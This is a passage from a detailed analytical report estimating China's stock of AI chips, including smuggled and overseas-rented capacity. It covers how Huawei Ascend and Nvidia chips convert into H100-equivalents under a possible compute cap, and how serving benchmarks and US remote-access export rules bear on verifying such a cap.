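| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 0.17 |
| Smuggled chips | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1.20 |
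| Rented abroad | not estimated | 1,026,000 | not estimated |

The H20 is the most common chip in the table, but all the H20s together have less than half the rated computing power of the Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk warns that this measure undervalues the H20. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, and it may serve models better than an H100. The ratings of the A800 and H800 may instead overstate their performance in large training runs, because Nvidia designed them for China with nearly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips.

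Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimates because Nvidia and AMD report their sales, but the counts still differ. ChinaTalk counts about 1.9 million legally imported Nvidia chips over several years, while IDC counts 2.2 million for 2025 alone. Adding the chips smuggled in that year would not close the gap, so IDC probably includes weaker products that ChinaTalk leaves out.

It is also unclear how many H200s have arrived. HWSW reports that in January 2026 the Chinese leadership allowed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to import large quantities of them, which is hard to reconcile with that month's reported instruction not to buy the chip unless necessary. ChinaTalk excludes the H200 orders because it could not confirm them.

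ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how many chips China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrives at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the demand estimate depends heavily on one assumption. It finds a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

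Official totals are much better known but harder to use, because the reports below don't give the number format. China had 1,590 exaFLOPS (quintillions of operations per second) of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). The total rose to 2,185 by the end of June 2026 (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,592 by the end of September (WAM, *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%*, 2026). In FP16, the end-2025 total would equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. In FP8, it would equal only 0.8 million. FP16 therefore looks more likely, but the match could be a coincidence if official counts missed many private or smuggled chips.

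### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that these cases are about a quarter of all smuggling, then deducts for false allegations and chips that never reached China, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by each seller's likely annual sales, which gives about 700,000.

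Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single case, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that a larger share of the 2025 chips were B200s and B300s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. An inspector who knew the exact number of smuggled chips would still need to know which models they were to calculate their total computing power.

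Chinese records may be a better source than foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials than from American ones. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that B300s, which Nvidia may not sell to China, recently turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

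### Capacity rented abroad

Without importing foreign chips, Chinese companies can also rent time on them in other countries. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

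Estimates of the total are very rough. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up known projects and applying a multiplier for unknown ones. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million, and mainly concludes that nobody knows. Hutong Research puts the share for overseas data centres at 30%, somewhat below the 36% that ChinaTalk's median implies.

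ChinaTalk also suggests that long-distance delays make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. This seems wrong because, although training needs fast links among the chips in a cluster, engineers can start and monitor a run from another country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

Until November 2026, American export rules mostly did not restrict this business. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company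 access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are roughly fifty times the threshold.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers providers that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends around mid-February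 2027.

The effects reached Chinese developers almost immediately. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI has warned its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months without overseas computing.

Large companies are revising their 2027 budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on Nvidia chips, and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier, and Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs, would get more orders. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips, and ByteDance on its own designs, while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies have not settled the amounts because they do not yet know how strictly Washington will enforce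 the rule. Total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers may also slow, according to three of Reuters' sources, so domestic chips may replace only part of the lost capacity.

The money would also buy less arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 delivers about 3.4 times as many FP4 operations per dollar as an Ascend 950DT, assuming the Ascend costs $20,000. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the shift should hurt training more than decoding.

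### Whose allowance rented chips would use

Tencent rents 15,000 B200s in Japan, where a Japanese company operates them. If China were under a cap, its negotiators would have to decide whose total should include these chips.

Counting chips by location is easier to check, because inspectors can visit a building without knowing its customers. But a Chinese firm that had used up its allowance could rent more capacity abroad, and the cap would limit only what it runs at home. Counting by user, as the American rule does based on the customer's headquarters, would include that rented capacity. This method requires providers to disclose who their customers are and who owns them, though some customers rent through intermediaries. If two countries under caps used different methods, the same chips could count twice or not at all.

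ChinaTalk's median estimates put China's total at 1.8 million H100-equivalents if chips are counted by location and 2.8 million if they are counted by user. Under a cap of 2.5 million, China would have room to grow if the agreement used the first count and would already be over the limit if it used the second.

The American threshold would need changes to work as an allowance. It limits what a Chinese company can get from one data centre or linked group, and apparently does not add up what the company rents from unconnected providers. It also does not cover the chips the company owns in China.

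### How owners run mixed fleets

A company with several kinds of chip usually uses scheduling software to send each job to a group of identical chips. One group might serve a chatbot while another trains a new model. Cunningham names several Chinese platforms that schedule jobs this way, including SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink. These platforms also make it easier to move a model from one maker's chips to another's.

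Splitting one training run across different makers' chips is much harder. In the usual method, each chip processes part of the data, then all the chips exchange results before the next step. If an H100 and an Ascend 950 receive equal shares, the H100 finishes in about half the time and waits. Together they are rated at 1.5 H100-equivalents but do the work of about 1.0. Giving the H100 twice as much data would in principle remove the wait, but the chips also use different communication software and may not support the same number formats. The Ascend 910C, for example, has no FP8 circuits. Cunningham describes the public evidence of training a single model on several vendors' chips as limited and cites no completed run.

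Companies seem to assign different kinds of work to different chips. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. DeepSeek also has about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, according to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly handle its current serving load and much of the later stages of training. Chips from smaller makers can run experiments and serve models, which leaves large uniform clusters free for the main training runs.

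A fleet's total rating can overstate the compute available for a single training run. Suppose a private firm has 5,000 H100s and 9,900 Ascend 950s. Its fleet counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same as that of a firm with 10,000 H100s. But if the first firm cannot combine its two groups of chips, its largest training run can use only 5,000 H100-equivalents. Both fleets would count equally against a capacity cap, although only the second firm could use all its chips to train one model.

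### Idle state capacity

Some chips in state-funded centres may be little used, but the evidence is mostly general. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies among the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports, without figures, that data centres stand idle under a national programme to move computing to western provinces, where land and power are cheap, and that operators struggle to sell the capacity. Neither the 71.4% rack occupancy that Study Times cited nor ChinaTalk's 20%, an assumption about the whole national fleet, is specific to state-funded AI chips.

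A capacity cap counts idle chips, so if a state centre left 40% of its 19,800 Ascend 950s unused, those idle chips would still use about 4,000 H100-equivalents of the national allowance.

The government is trying to use spare capacity through a national computing network that pools public and private data centres. Its trial platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule 110,000 petaFLOPS, about 7% of the official national total at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. If the spare chips are mostly Ascends, private firms can use them only for models they have adapted to Huawei's software.

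## What the chips are rated at on paper

To add up the chips in a mixed fleet, an inspector has to convert each type's rating into a common unit. Chipmakers publish most of the figures needed. But Huawei sells several versions of a chip under one name, and how many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip depends on the number format.

The table gives dense rates in teraFLOPS because Huawei's ratings do not assume sparsity. Comparing the H100's sparse FP8 rate with the Ascend 950DT's 1,034 teraFLOPS would make the H100 look 3.8 times as fast, but its dense rate is 1.9 times as high.

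| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, slowest version | 280 | none | none | 32 | 0.8 | 4,480 | 0.28 |
| Ascend 910B, fastest version | 400 | none | none | 64 | 1.6 | 6,400 | 0.40 |
| Ascend 910C | ≈752 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | ≈12,000 | ≈0.76 |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | 7,776 | 0.49 |
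| Ascend 950DT, 28 cores | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 96 | 4.0 | 6,800 | 0.43 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4.0 | 8,752 | 0.55 |
| Cambricon and T-Head chips | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia H20 | – | – | – | – | – | ≈2,400 | ≈0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 15,840 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1,979 | none | – | – | 15,840 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | ≈2,350 | ≈4,700 | – | – | – | ≈37,500 | ≈2.4 |
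| Nvidia B300 | – | ≈4,700 | 13,500 | – | 8.0 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

"None" means that the chip has no circuits for the format, a dash marks a missing figure, and ≈ marks an estimate.

The 910B figures come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that collected them from Huawei's technical documents. The hardware specialist Glenn Lockwood reports the 950 series ratings from Huawei's white paper. Epoch AI gives the B300's FP4 rate and bandwidth.

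The 910C estimate is based on *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow. The paper reports the chip's output in both tokens per second and tokens per second per teraFLOPS. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,504 teraFLOPS for 8-bit integers, and half of that for FP16.

The remaining Nvidia rows are partly inferred. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The H20's rating is the average implied by ChinaTalk's fleet estimate. The B200's rating comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which puts the 910C at about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance. Because that fraction is rounded, the B200's rating could be off by about a tenth.

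ChinaTalk's average of 0.17 H100-equivalents for the smaller Chinese makers is a poor substitute for a rating of any particular Cambricon or T-Head product.

### Converting the Ascend 950DT and the B300

Huawei rates the Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, or 0.51 H100-equivalents. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, or 3.41 H100-equivalents.

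By TPP, then, one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950DTs. Comparing their FP4 speeds directly, 13,500 against 2,000, gives the same ratio.

In FP8 the gap is narrower. If the B300 runs FP8 at the same speed as earlier Blackwell chips, about 4,700 teraFLOPS, it equals 4.7 Ascend 950DTs. On these figures the B300 is nearly three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two times. Because TPP uses a chip's highest score, the FP4 speed sets the B300's rating even if its owner never uses FP4.

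If each user had an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would cover 19,800 Ascend 950DTs or about 2,930 B300s at their headline ratings. Either fleet would be rated at 39.6 quintillion FP4 operations per second. In FP8, the Ascends would be rated at 19.8 quintillion and the B300s at about 13.8 quintillion. A private firm training in FP8 on B300s would therefore get about 30 percent less rated speed from its allowance than a state centre using Ascends.

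If the cap used FP8 speeds instead, the firm could own about 4,200 B300s under the same allowance. The choice of format would shift computing power from one user to another, even though neither had bought a better chip.

Bit length is also a poor guide to a format's precision. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) claims that the company's own 8-bit format, HiF8, is nearly as precise as FP16 and runs at about FP8 speed. If he is right, a 950DT running HiF8 at 1,034 teraFLOPS could do some of the work that an H100 does in FP16 at 990. The two chips would be nearly equal on that work, although the 950DT counts as about half an H100.

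### Several ratings under one name

The headline figure of 8,000 is rounded. According to Lockwood, Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 active cores, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. Huawei's product pages show that it builds machines with the smaller versions. A cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD contains 64 chips and delivers 58.8 petaFLOPS in FP8, or 919 teraFLOPS per chip, which matches the 32-core version. The eight chips in the Atlas 650E server deliver 6.43 petaFLOPS, or 804 teraFLOPS each, which matches the 28-core version.

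The TPP of a 950DT can therefore be anywhere from 6,800 to 8,752. To fill an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the state centre would need about 18,100 of the fastest chips or 23,300 of the slowest. An inspector who knows only that the centre has "950DTs" could misjudge its total compute by more than a quarter.

The rating also depends partly on which circuits are counted. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication, and vector units, which handle steps that work through a list of numbers one by one. In Lockwood's figures, the 36-core chip gains 487 teraFLOPS between FP16 and FP8, and another 973 between FP8 and FP4. These figures fit matrix units that run at 487 teraFLOPS in FP16 and double their speed at each step, plus vector units that add about 60 in every format.

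The chip's TPP would be about 7,800 with the matrix units alone. The vector units raise it to 8,752 because they add 60 teraFLOPS at FP16, which TPP multiplies by 16. An exporter would probably have to report the larger number under the American rule.

CSET found that Huawei counted only matrix units when rating the original Ascend 910, but both matrix and vector units for the 910B. The official rating rose from 320 to 400 teraFLOPS between the two chips, and 20 teraFLOPS of that increase came from the new way of counting.

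### Why the older 910C outranks the 950DT

The 910C went into large-scale use in 2025, before the 950DT, but it has a higher TPP, at about 12,000 against 8,752 for the fastest 950DT. One reason is that the 910C has more silicon. Epoch AI estimates that its two logic dies are about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's about 400. It thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC can make a larger share of them without defects.

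The 910C loses its advantage in the formats many newer models use. It supports FP16 and INT8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits, but has no FP8 circuits. A training run designed for FP8 would have to use FP16 on the 910C, at about 752 teraFLOPS, while the 950DT can run it in FP8 at 1,034. In FP4 the 950DT reaches 2,007, whereas the 910C's best substitute is INT8 at about 1,504.

INT8 works well for many finished models. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to INT8. Across 16 benchmarks, the converted model never scored more than 0.73 percentage points below DeepSeek's own service. The engineers kept the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits, and Huawei has an interest in a good result.

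Training is harder in INT8 than in FP8. INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 has more of its values close to zero, so it can represent both the very small and the fairly large numbers that training produces in the same calculation. The 910C's INT8 rating is therefore a reasonable guide to its performance in serving but not in FP8 training.

A cap based on TPP would encourage owners to retire the 910C. A centre with 10,000 of them uses about 7,600 H100-equivalents of its allowance. Replacing them with 10,000 of the fastest 950DTs would cut that to 5,500 and raise its rated speed in FP8 training by about 38 percent. If the centre trained in FP16 instead, its rated speed would fall by about 27 percent.

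### Memory bandwidth

The B300's memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second and the 950DT's is 4. By that measure one B300 equals two 950DTs, compared with 6.75 by TPP. The difference matters for decode, which memory usually limits. In the equal-allowance example, the 19,800 Ascends can fetch 79 petabytes per second from memory and the 2,930 B300s can fetch about 23.

The slower versions of the 950DT are especially attractive for serving models. The 28-core chip uses 22 percent less of the allowance than the 36-core chip but has the same bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second. An owner could therefore buy more of the slower chips and raise the fleet's total bandwidth without exceeding the cap. However, each chip in the Atlas 650E has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 144 in the largest version, so large models would have to be spread over more chips.

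### CloudMatrix 384

The ratings also leave out the connections between chips, where Huawei has put much of its effort. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 of Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors into one machine that fills 16 racks. Twelve of the racks hold 48 servers with eight 910Cs each, and the other four hold the switches that connect the servers.

Any chip in the machine can send data to any other at up to 392 gigabytes per second. According to Zuo and colleagues, the speed drops by less than 3 percent when the data crosses from one server to another. Each chip's link to the outside of the machine carries only 50 gigabytes per second, about an eighth as much.

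Fast links are useful for models built from many smaller networks called experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer that uses them and picks eight for each token. Zuo and colleagues put one expert on each of 320 dies, with the extra dies holding copies, so data for every token has to travel between chips many times. With slower links, the chips would spend more time waiting for data.

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis compare Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix delivers about 300 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, almost twice as much as the NVL72, with 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It also uses 4.1 times the power. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using five times as many. A cap measured in H100-equivalents allows this as long as the total stays under the cap.

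A full CloudMatrix counts as about 290 H100-equivalents. Its 48 servers would have the same total if they ran separately, although they would be much worse at serving a model like DeepSeek-R1. A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, counts compute this way, by adding up the TPP of the individual chips. It covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and gives CloudMatrix 384 as an example. About 22 Ascend 910Cs would exceed that threshold.

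Lockwood notes that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C machines by September 2026. The machine's successor uses the 950DT. Xu announced a version with up to 8,192 chips, while Huawei's product page lists versions with 64 or 1,024, so an inspector could not tell from the machine's name alone how much computing power it has.

### Electricity

A chip's rating doesn't measure its power use either. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs, which together count as about 31 H100-equivalents. That is about 3.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, that a 10-megawatt facility holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, implies roughly 1 kilowatt each.

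A state centre that filled an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents with these cabinets would draw about 32 megawatts, not counting the power to cool the building. It would be easier to spot by satellite than a centre with the same rating in H100s, but an inspector who estimated its computing power from its electricity use alone would overstate it about threefold.

### Checking a rating from outside

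An outsider can check a chip's rating without seeing the owner's models or data. A chip's maximum speed is its number of cores multiplied by the operations each core performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. CSET used this method for the 910B, whose cores each perform 8,704 FP16 operations per cycle. A version with 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz should reach 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion, or 313 teraFLOPS, which matches Huawei's official figure.

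Some of Huawei's documents gave that version a clock speed of 1.65 gigahertz, which would produce only 287 teraFLOPS. CSET concluded that the clock speed was a misprint.

For the 910C, which has 48 cores, the same formula gives 752 teraFLOPS at 1.8 gigahertz, matching the estimate from Zuo and colleagues' token rates. Huawei's claim of "up to 300 PFLOPS" for 384 chips implies 781 teraFLOPS each, about 4 percent more, but the 300 looks rounded. An inspector with access to a machine could also time a large matrix multiplication. Huawei says tests of its Atlas 650E may differ from the theoretical rating by less than 1 percent.

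Counting the chips may be harder than rating them. The 910C consists of two dies in one package, and Huawei's software treats each die as a processor. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, a guide to assigning jobs on the hardware behind CloudMatrix, describes eight modules per server with two "Ascend AI Processors" in each. A software inventory of a full CloudMatrix could therefore list 768 processors. If an inspector rated each one as a whole 910C, the machine would count as about 580 H100-equivalents, twice the correct number.

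CSET concluded from later documents listing 24 cores that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the specifications of the 910B. But Zuo and colleagues describe 24 cores on each of the 910C's two dies, so those documents probably covered only one die.

A conversion table would also need regular updates. Lockwood reports that Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. The company's 2025 roadmap listed the 960 at twice the 950's speed, which would give the 960 a TPP of about 16,000, roughly the same as an H100.

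## What the chips deliver when serving models

Operators judge a chip by how many tokens it produces per second and how long users wait for them. Decoding for many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each pass through the weights takes longer, so each answer appears more slowly. A throughput figure therefore means little without the delay, which engineers usually give as the time per output token. At 50 milliseconds per token, a user receives 20 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read.

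### The Ascend 910C in 2025

Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow ran the most detailed public test of the Ascend 910C themselves. In June 2025 Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 running SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program.

| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | 910C as a share of the H100 |
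|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default setup | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| Prefill, projected with perfect balancing | 6,688 | 7,417 | 90% |
| Decode | 1,943 (49.4 ms per token) | 2,172 (55.6 ms per token) | 89% |

Zuo and colleagues projected the paper's headline prefill figure, 6,688, by assuming that work spreads perfectly evenly over the model's experts, which did not happen in the test. The decode figure depends on multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts an extra token at each step and keeps it if it is right. They assumed that 70 percent of drafts are right, which yields 1.7 tokens per step. At 50 percent, decode throughput would be about 12 percent lower. The H100 figure rests on the same assumption, so the ratio between the chips would not change.

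The 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents on paper, so decoding at about 90 percent of the H100's throughput is better than its rating suggests. But the two systems did not run the same requests, and the H100 was decoding for 128 users at once while the 910C was decoding for 96. The choice of baseline also matters. The 910C's default prefill result is 72 percent of the 7,839 tokens per second that DeepSeek published for the H800, which has nearly the H100's arithmetic speed. That is slightly below the 910C's rating, although Zuo and colleagues think DeepSeek's result may reflect near-ideal load balancing.

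The delay limit matters even more. When Zuo and colleagues tightened it from 50 to 30 milliseconds per token, decode throughput fell from 1,943 to 974 tokens per second. At 15 milliseconds it fell to 538, because each chip could decode for only eight users at a time. Throughput varied by a factor of 3.6 on the same chip, with the same model and software, so a conversion factor based on decoding would have to specify the delay limit.

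### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. It also published figures from live traffic on its V4.1 Flash model. The figures cover about two hours and compare the Ascend 950DT with a Blackwell-generation Nvidia configuration, according to World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on the Ascends and 205 on the Nvidia chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that each Ascend user received about 138 tokens per second once an answer began.

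The Ascend's throughput per chip was 33 percent of the Nvidia chip's in prefill and 42 percent in decode, according to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). DeepSeek also multiplied the tokens by its off-peak prices, which gives hourly revenue of about 118 yuan ($17.60) for each Ascend and $47.50 for each Nvidia chip. The Ascend's revenue is 37 percent of the Nvidia chip's. Because the same prices apply to both chips, this ratio measures relative useful output, with each kind of token weighted by its price.

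The accounts identify the Nvidia chip differently. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* refers only to an unnamed competitor, while the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid compares the Ascend with Nvidia's rack-mounted GB200. The table therefore shows the Ascend's rated performance as a share of the B200's and of the newer B300's, using the fastest version of the 950DT.

| Measure | 950DT as a share of the Nvidia chip | 950DTs per Nvidia chip |
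|---|---|---|
| TPP, against a B300 | 16% | 6.2 |
| FP8 rating, against a B200 | 22% | 4.5 |
| TPP, against a B200 | 23% | 4.3 |
| Prefill, DeepSeek's traffic | 33% | 3.0 |
| Revenue per hour, DeepSeek's traffic | 37% | 2.7 |
| Decode, DeepSeek's traffic | 42% | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% | 2.0 |

TecnoAndroid puts the Ascend even lower, at 17 percent of the GB200's FP8 speed. That would make the GB200's speed about 6,100 teraFLOPS, well above the B200's roughly 4,700, so 22 percent seems more likely.

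In all of these comparisons, the Ascend delivers a larger share of Blackwell's output than its TPP rating implies. If the Nvidia chip was in the B200 class, that share was about 1.4 times what TPP implies in prefill and 1.8 times in decode. By these figures, one Blackwell chip does the serving work of fewer than three Ascends, while DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had put the ratio at four.

The three production ratios are consistent with each other if a Blackwell fleet splits its chip-time evenly between prefill and decode. Serving the same requests would then take 0.5 ÷ 0.33 + 0.5 ÷ 0.42 = 2.7 times as many Ascends, and 1 ÷ 2.7 is 37 percent, which matches the revenue ratio. This agreement makes an error in any one of the measurements less likely, but does not confirm them.

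### Why the Ascend beats its rating

Memory explains most of the result in decode. The 950DT has about a fifth of the B200's arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth. Its decode performance is 42 percent of the B200's, which is closer to the memory ratio.

Prefill depends more on arithmetic, so a share of 33 percent is harder to explain, but caching may be part of the answer. When a user sends a follow-up question, the chip can reload the stored results for the earlier conversation and compute only the new text. TechNode reports that most input tokens in DeepSeek's traffic benefited from caching, and TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek's cache system found 97.2 percent of the tokens it looked for over more than 72 hours. At that rate, only about 2,700 of the 98,000 tokens in an average request would need computing. Loading the rest from storage depends on memory and links, where the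 Ascend is relatively strong. It is unclear from the accounts whether DeepSeek's prefill throughput counts cached tokens, so this explanation is a guess.

When few people are using it, the Ascend can generate a single answer at 332 tokens per second, 94 percent of the Nvidia chip's speed, according to CFi.CN. But the Nvidia chip can handle more than twice as much decoding when the service is busy, so a person testing the service alone might wrongly conclude that the chips are equal.

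By these results, a cap counted in H100-equivalents favours users who serve models on Ascends. An allowance of 10,000 covers about 18,100 of the fastest Ascend 950DTs or about 4,200 B200s. At 37 percent of a B200's serving each, the Ascends would do as much as about 6,700 B200s, nearly 60 percent more than the allowance would provide in Nvidia chips. The state centre using Ascends would still pay for more chips, buildings and electricity.

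### How far to trust the production figures

DeepSeek measured its own system, and no outside group had published a check of the figures by early December 2026. Most coverage repeats the company's statement. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who calls DeepInfer a mature system that massive user traffic has tested. Live traffic does expose a system to uneven demand and awkward requests that a laboratory benchmark may leave out, but DeepSeek chose the two hours it published, and nobody else can rerun the same traffic.

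The published code would allow only a partial check of the production figures. According to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, the code covers offline inference and the core functions of a large service, but an operator must add a cache system, staged deployment and load balancing. TecnoAndroid notes that DeepSeek kept back its own cache manager and the schedulers that separate prefill from decode. An inspector with a rack of Ascends could time the released code on standard prompts, but would learn little about the production figures, because they depended heavily on caching.

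DeepSeek also fitted its models to Huawei's chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes V4, the model family that DeepSeek released in April, as designed in part for serving on Ascend. DeepSeek let Huawei optimise its software for V4 before the release but did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. V4.1 Flash belongs to the same family. A model designed around Nvidia chips might do considerably worse on the 950DT, and private firms run many such models.

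DeepSeek probably did not neglect the Nvidia side of the comparison, because DeepInfer also supports Blackwell and DeepSeek earns more from each Nvidia chip. Still, a ratio from one model on one company's system is a weak basis for a national conversion factor.

The figures also don't show which chip is cheaper to run. Lianhe Zaobao points out that DeepSeek did not disclose chip prices, energy use or operating costs. Tenny Song, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80 percent when it serves V4.1 Flash on Ascends. Song cautions that DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for chips than its competitors do, so other companies should treat 80 percent as an upper benchmark.

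### Tests by outsiders

SemiAnalysis comes closest to an independent tester. It runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that times models on many chips and repeats the tests as the software improves. Its June article on V4 gives no throughput figure for any Ascend chip. In it, Shan and colleagues analyse a timing trace of V4 Flash running on 950DTs in a 16-way split. The trace, which they credit partly to Huawei, shows how the time is divided within a few decode steps. Huawei's software overlaps calculation with communication, and it keeps on the chip some scheduling work that other systems send back to the host computer.

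Shan and colleagues conclude that only Huawei and Nvidia had working, optimised software on the day DeepSeek released V4. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a year earlier, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. This is good evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can serve a leading Chinese model as soon as it is released, but it does not show how many tokens they produce.

The article also describes how Huawei avoids the assumption Zuo and colleagues had to make about drafted tokens. Huawei publishes the time for each decode step, and users multiply by the number of tokens their own traffic yields per step. A counting rule could use this method, because the share of correct drafts depends on what people ask the model.

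*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a follow-up that SemiAnalysis published in October, covers microbenchmarks of the Ascend 950PR and analyzes V4.1 Flash. A microbenchmark times a single operation, such as a memory read, so it tests a chip's ratings more directly than its serving output. The article cannot be used to check DeepSeek's production figures, because it appeared almost six weeks before them and the 950PR has only 40 percent of the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

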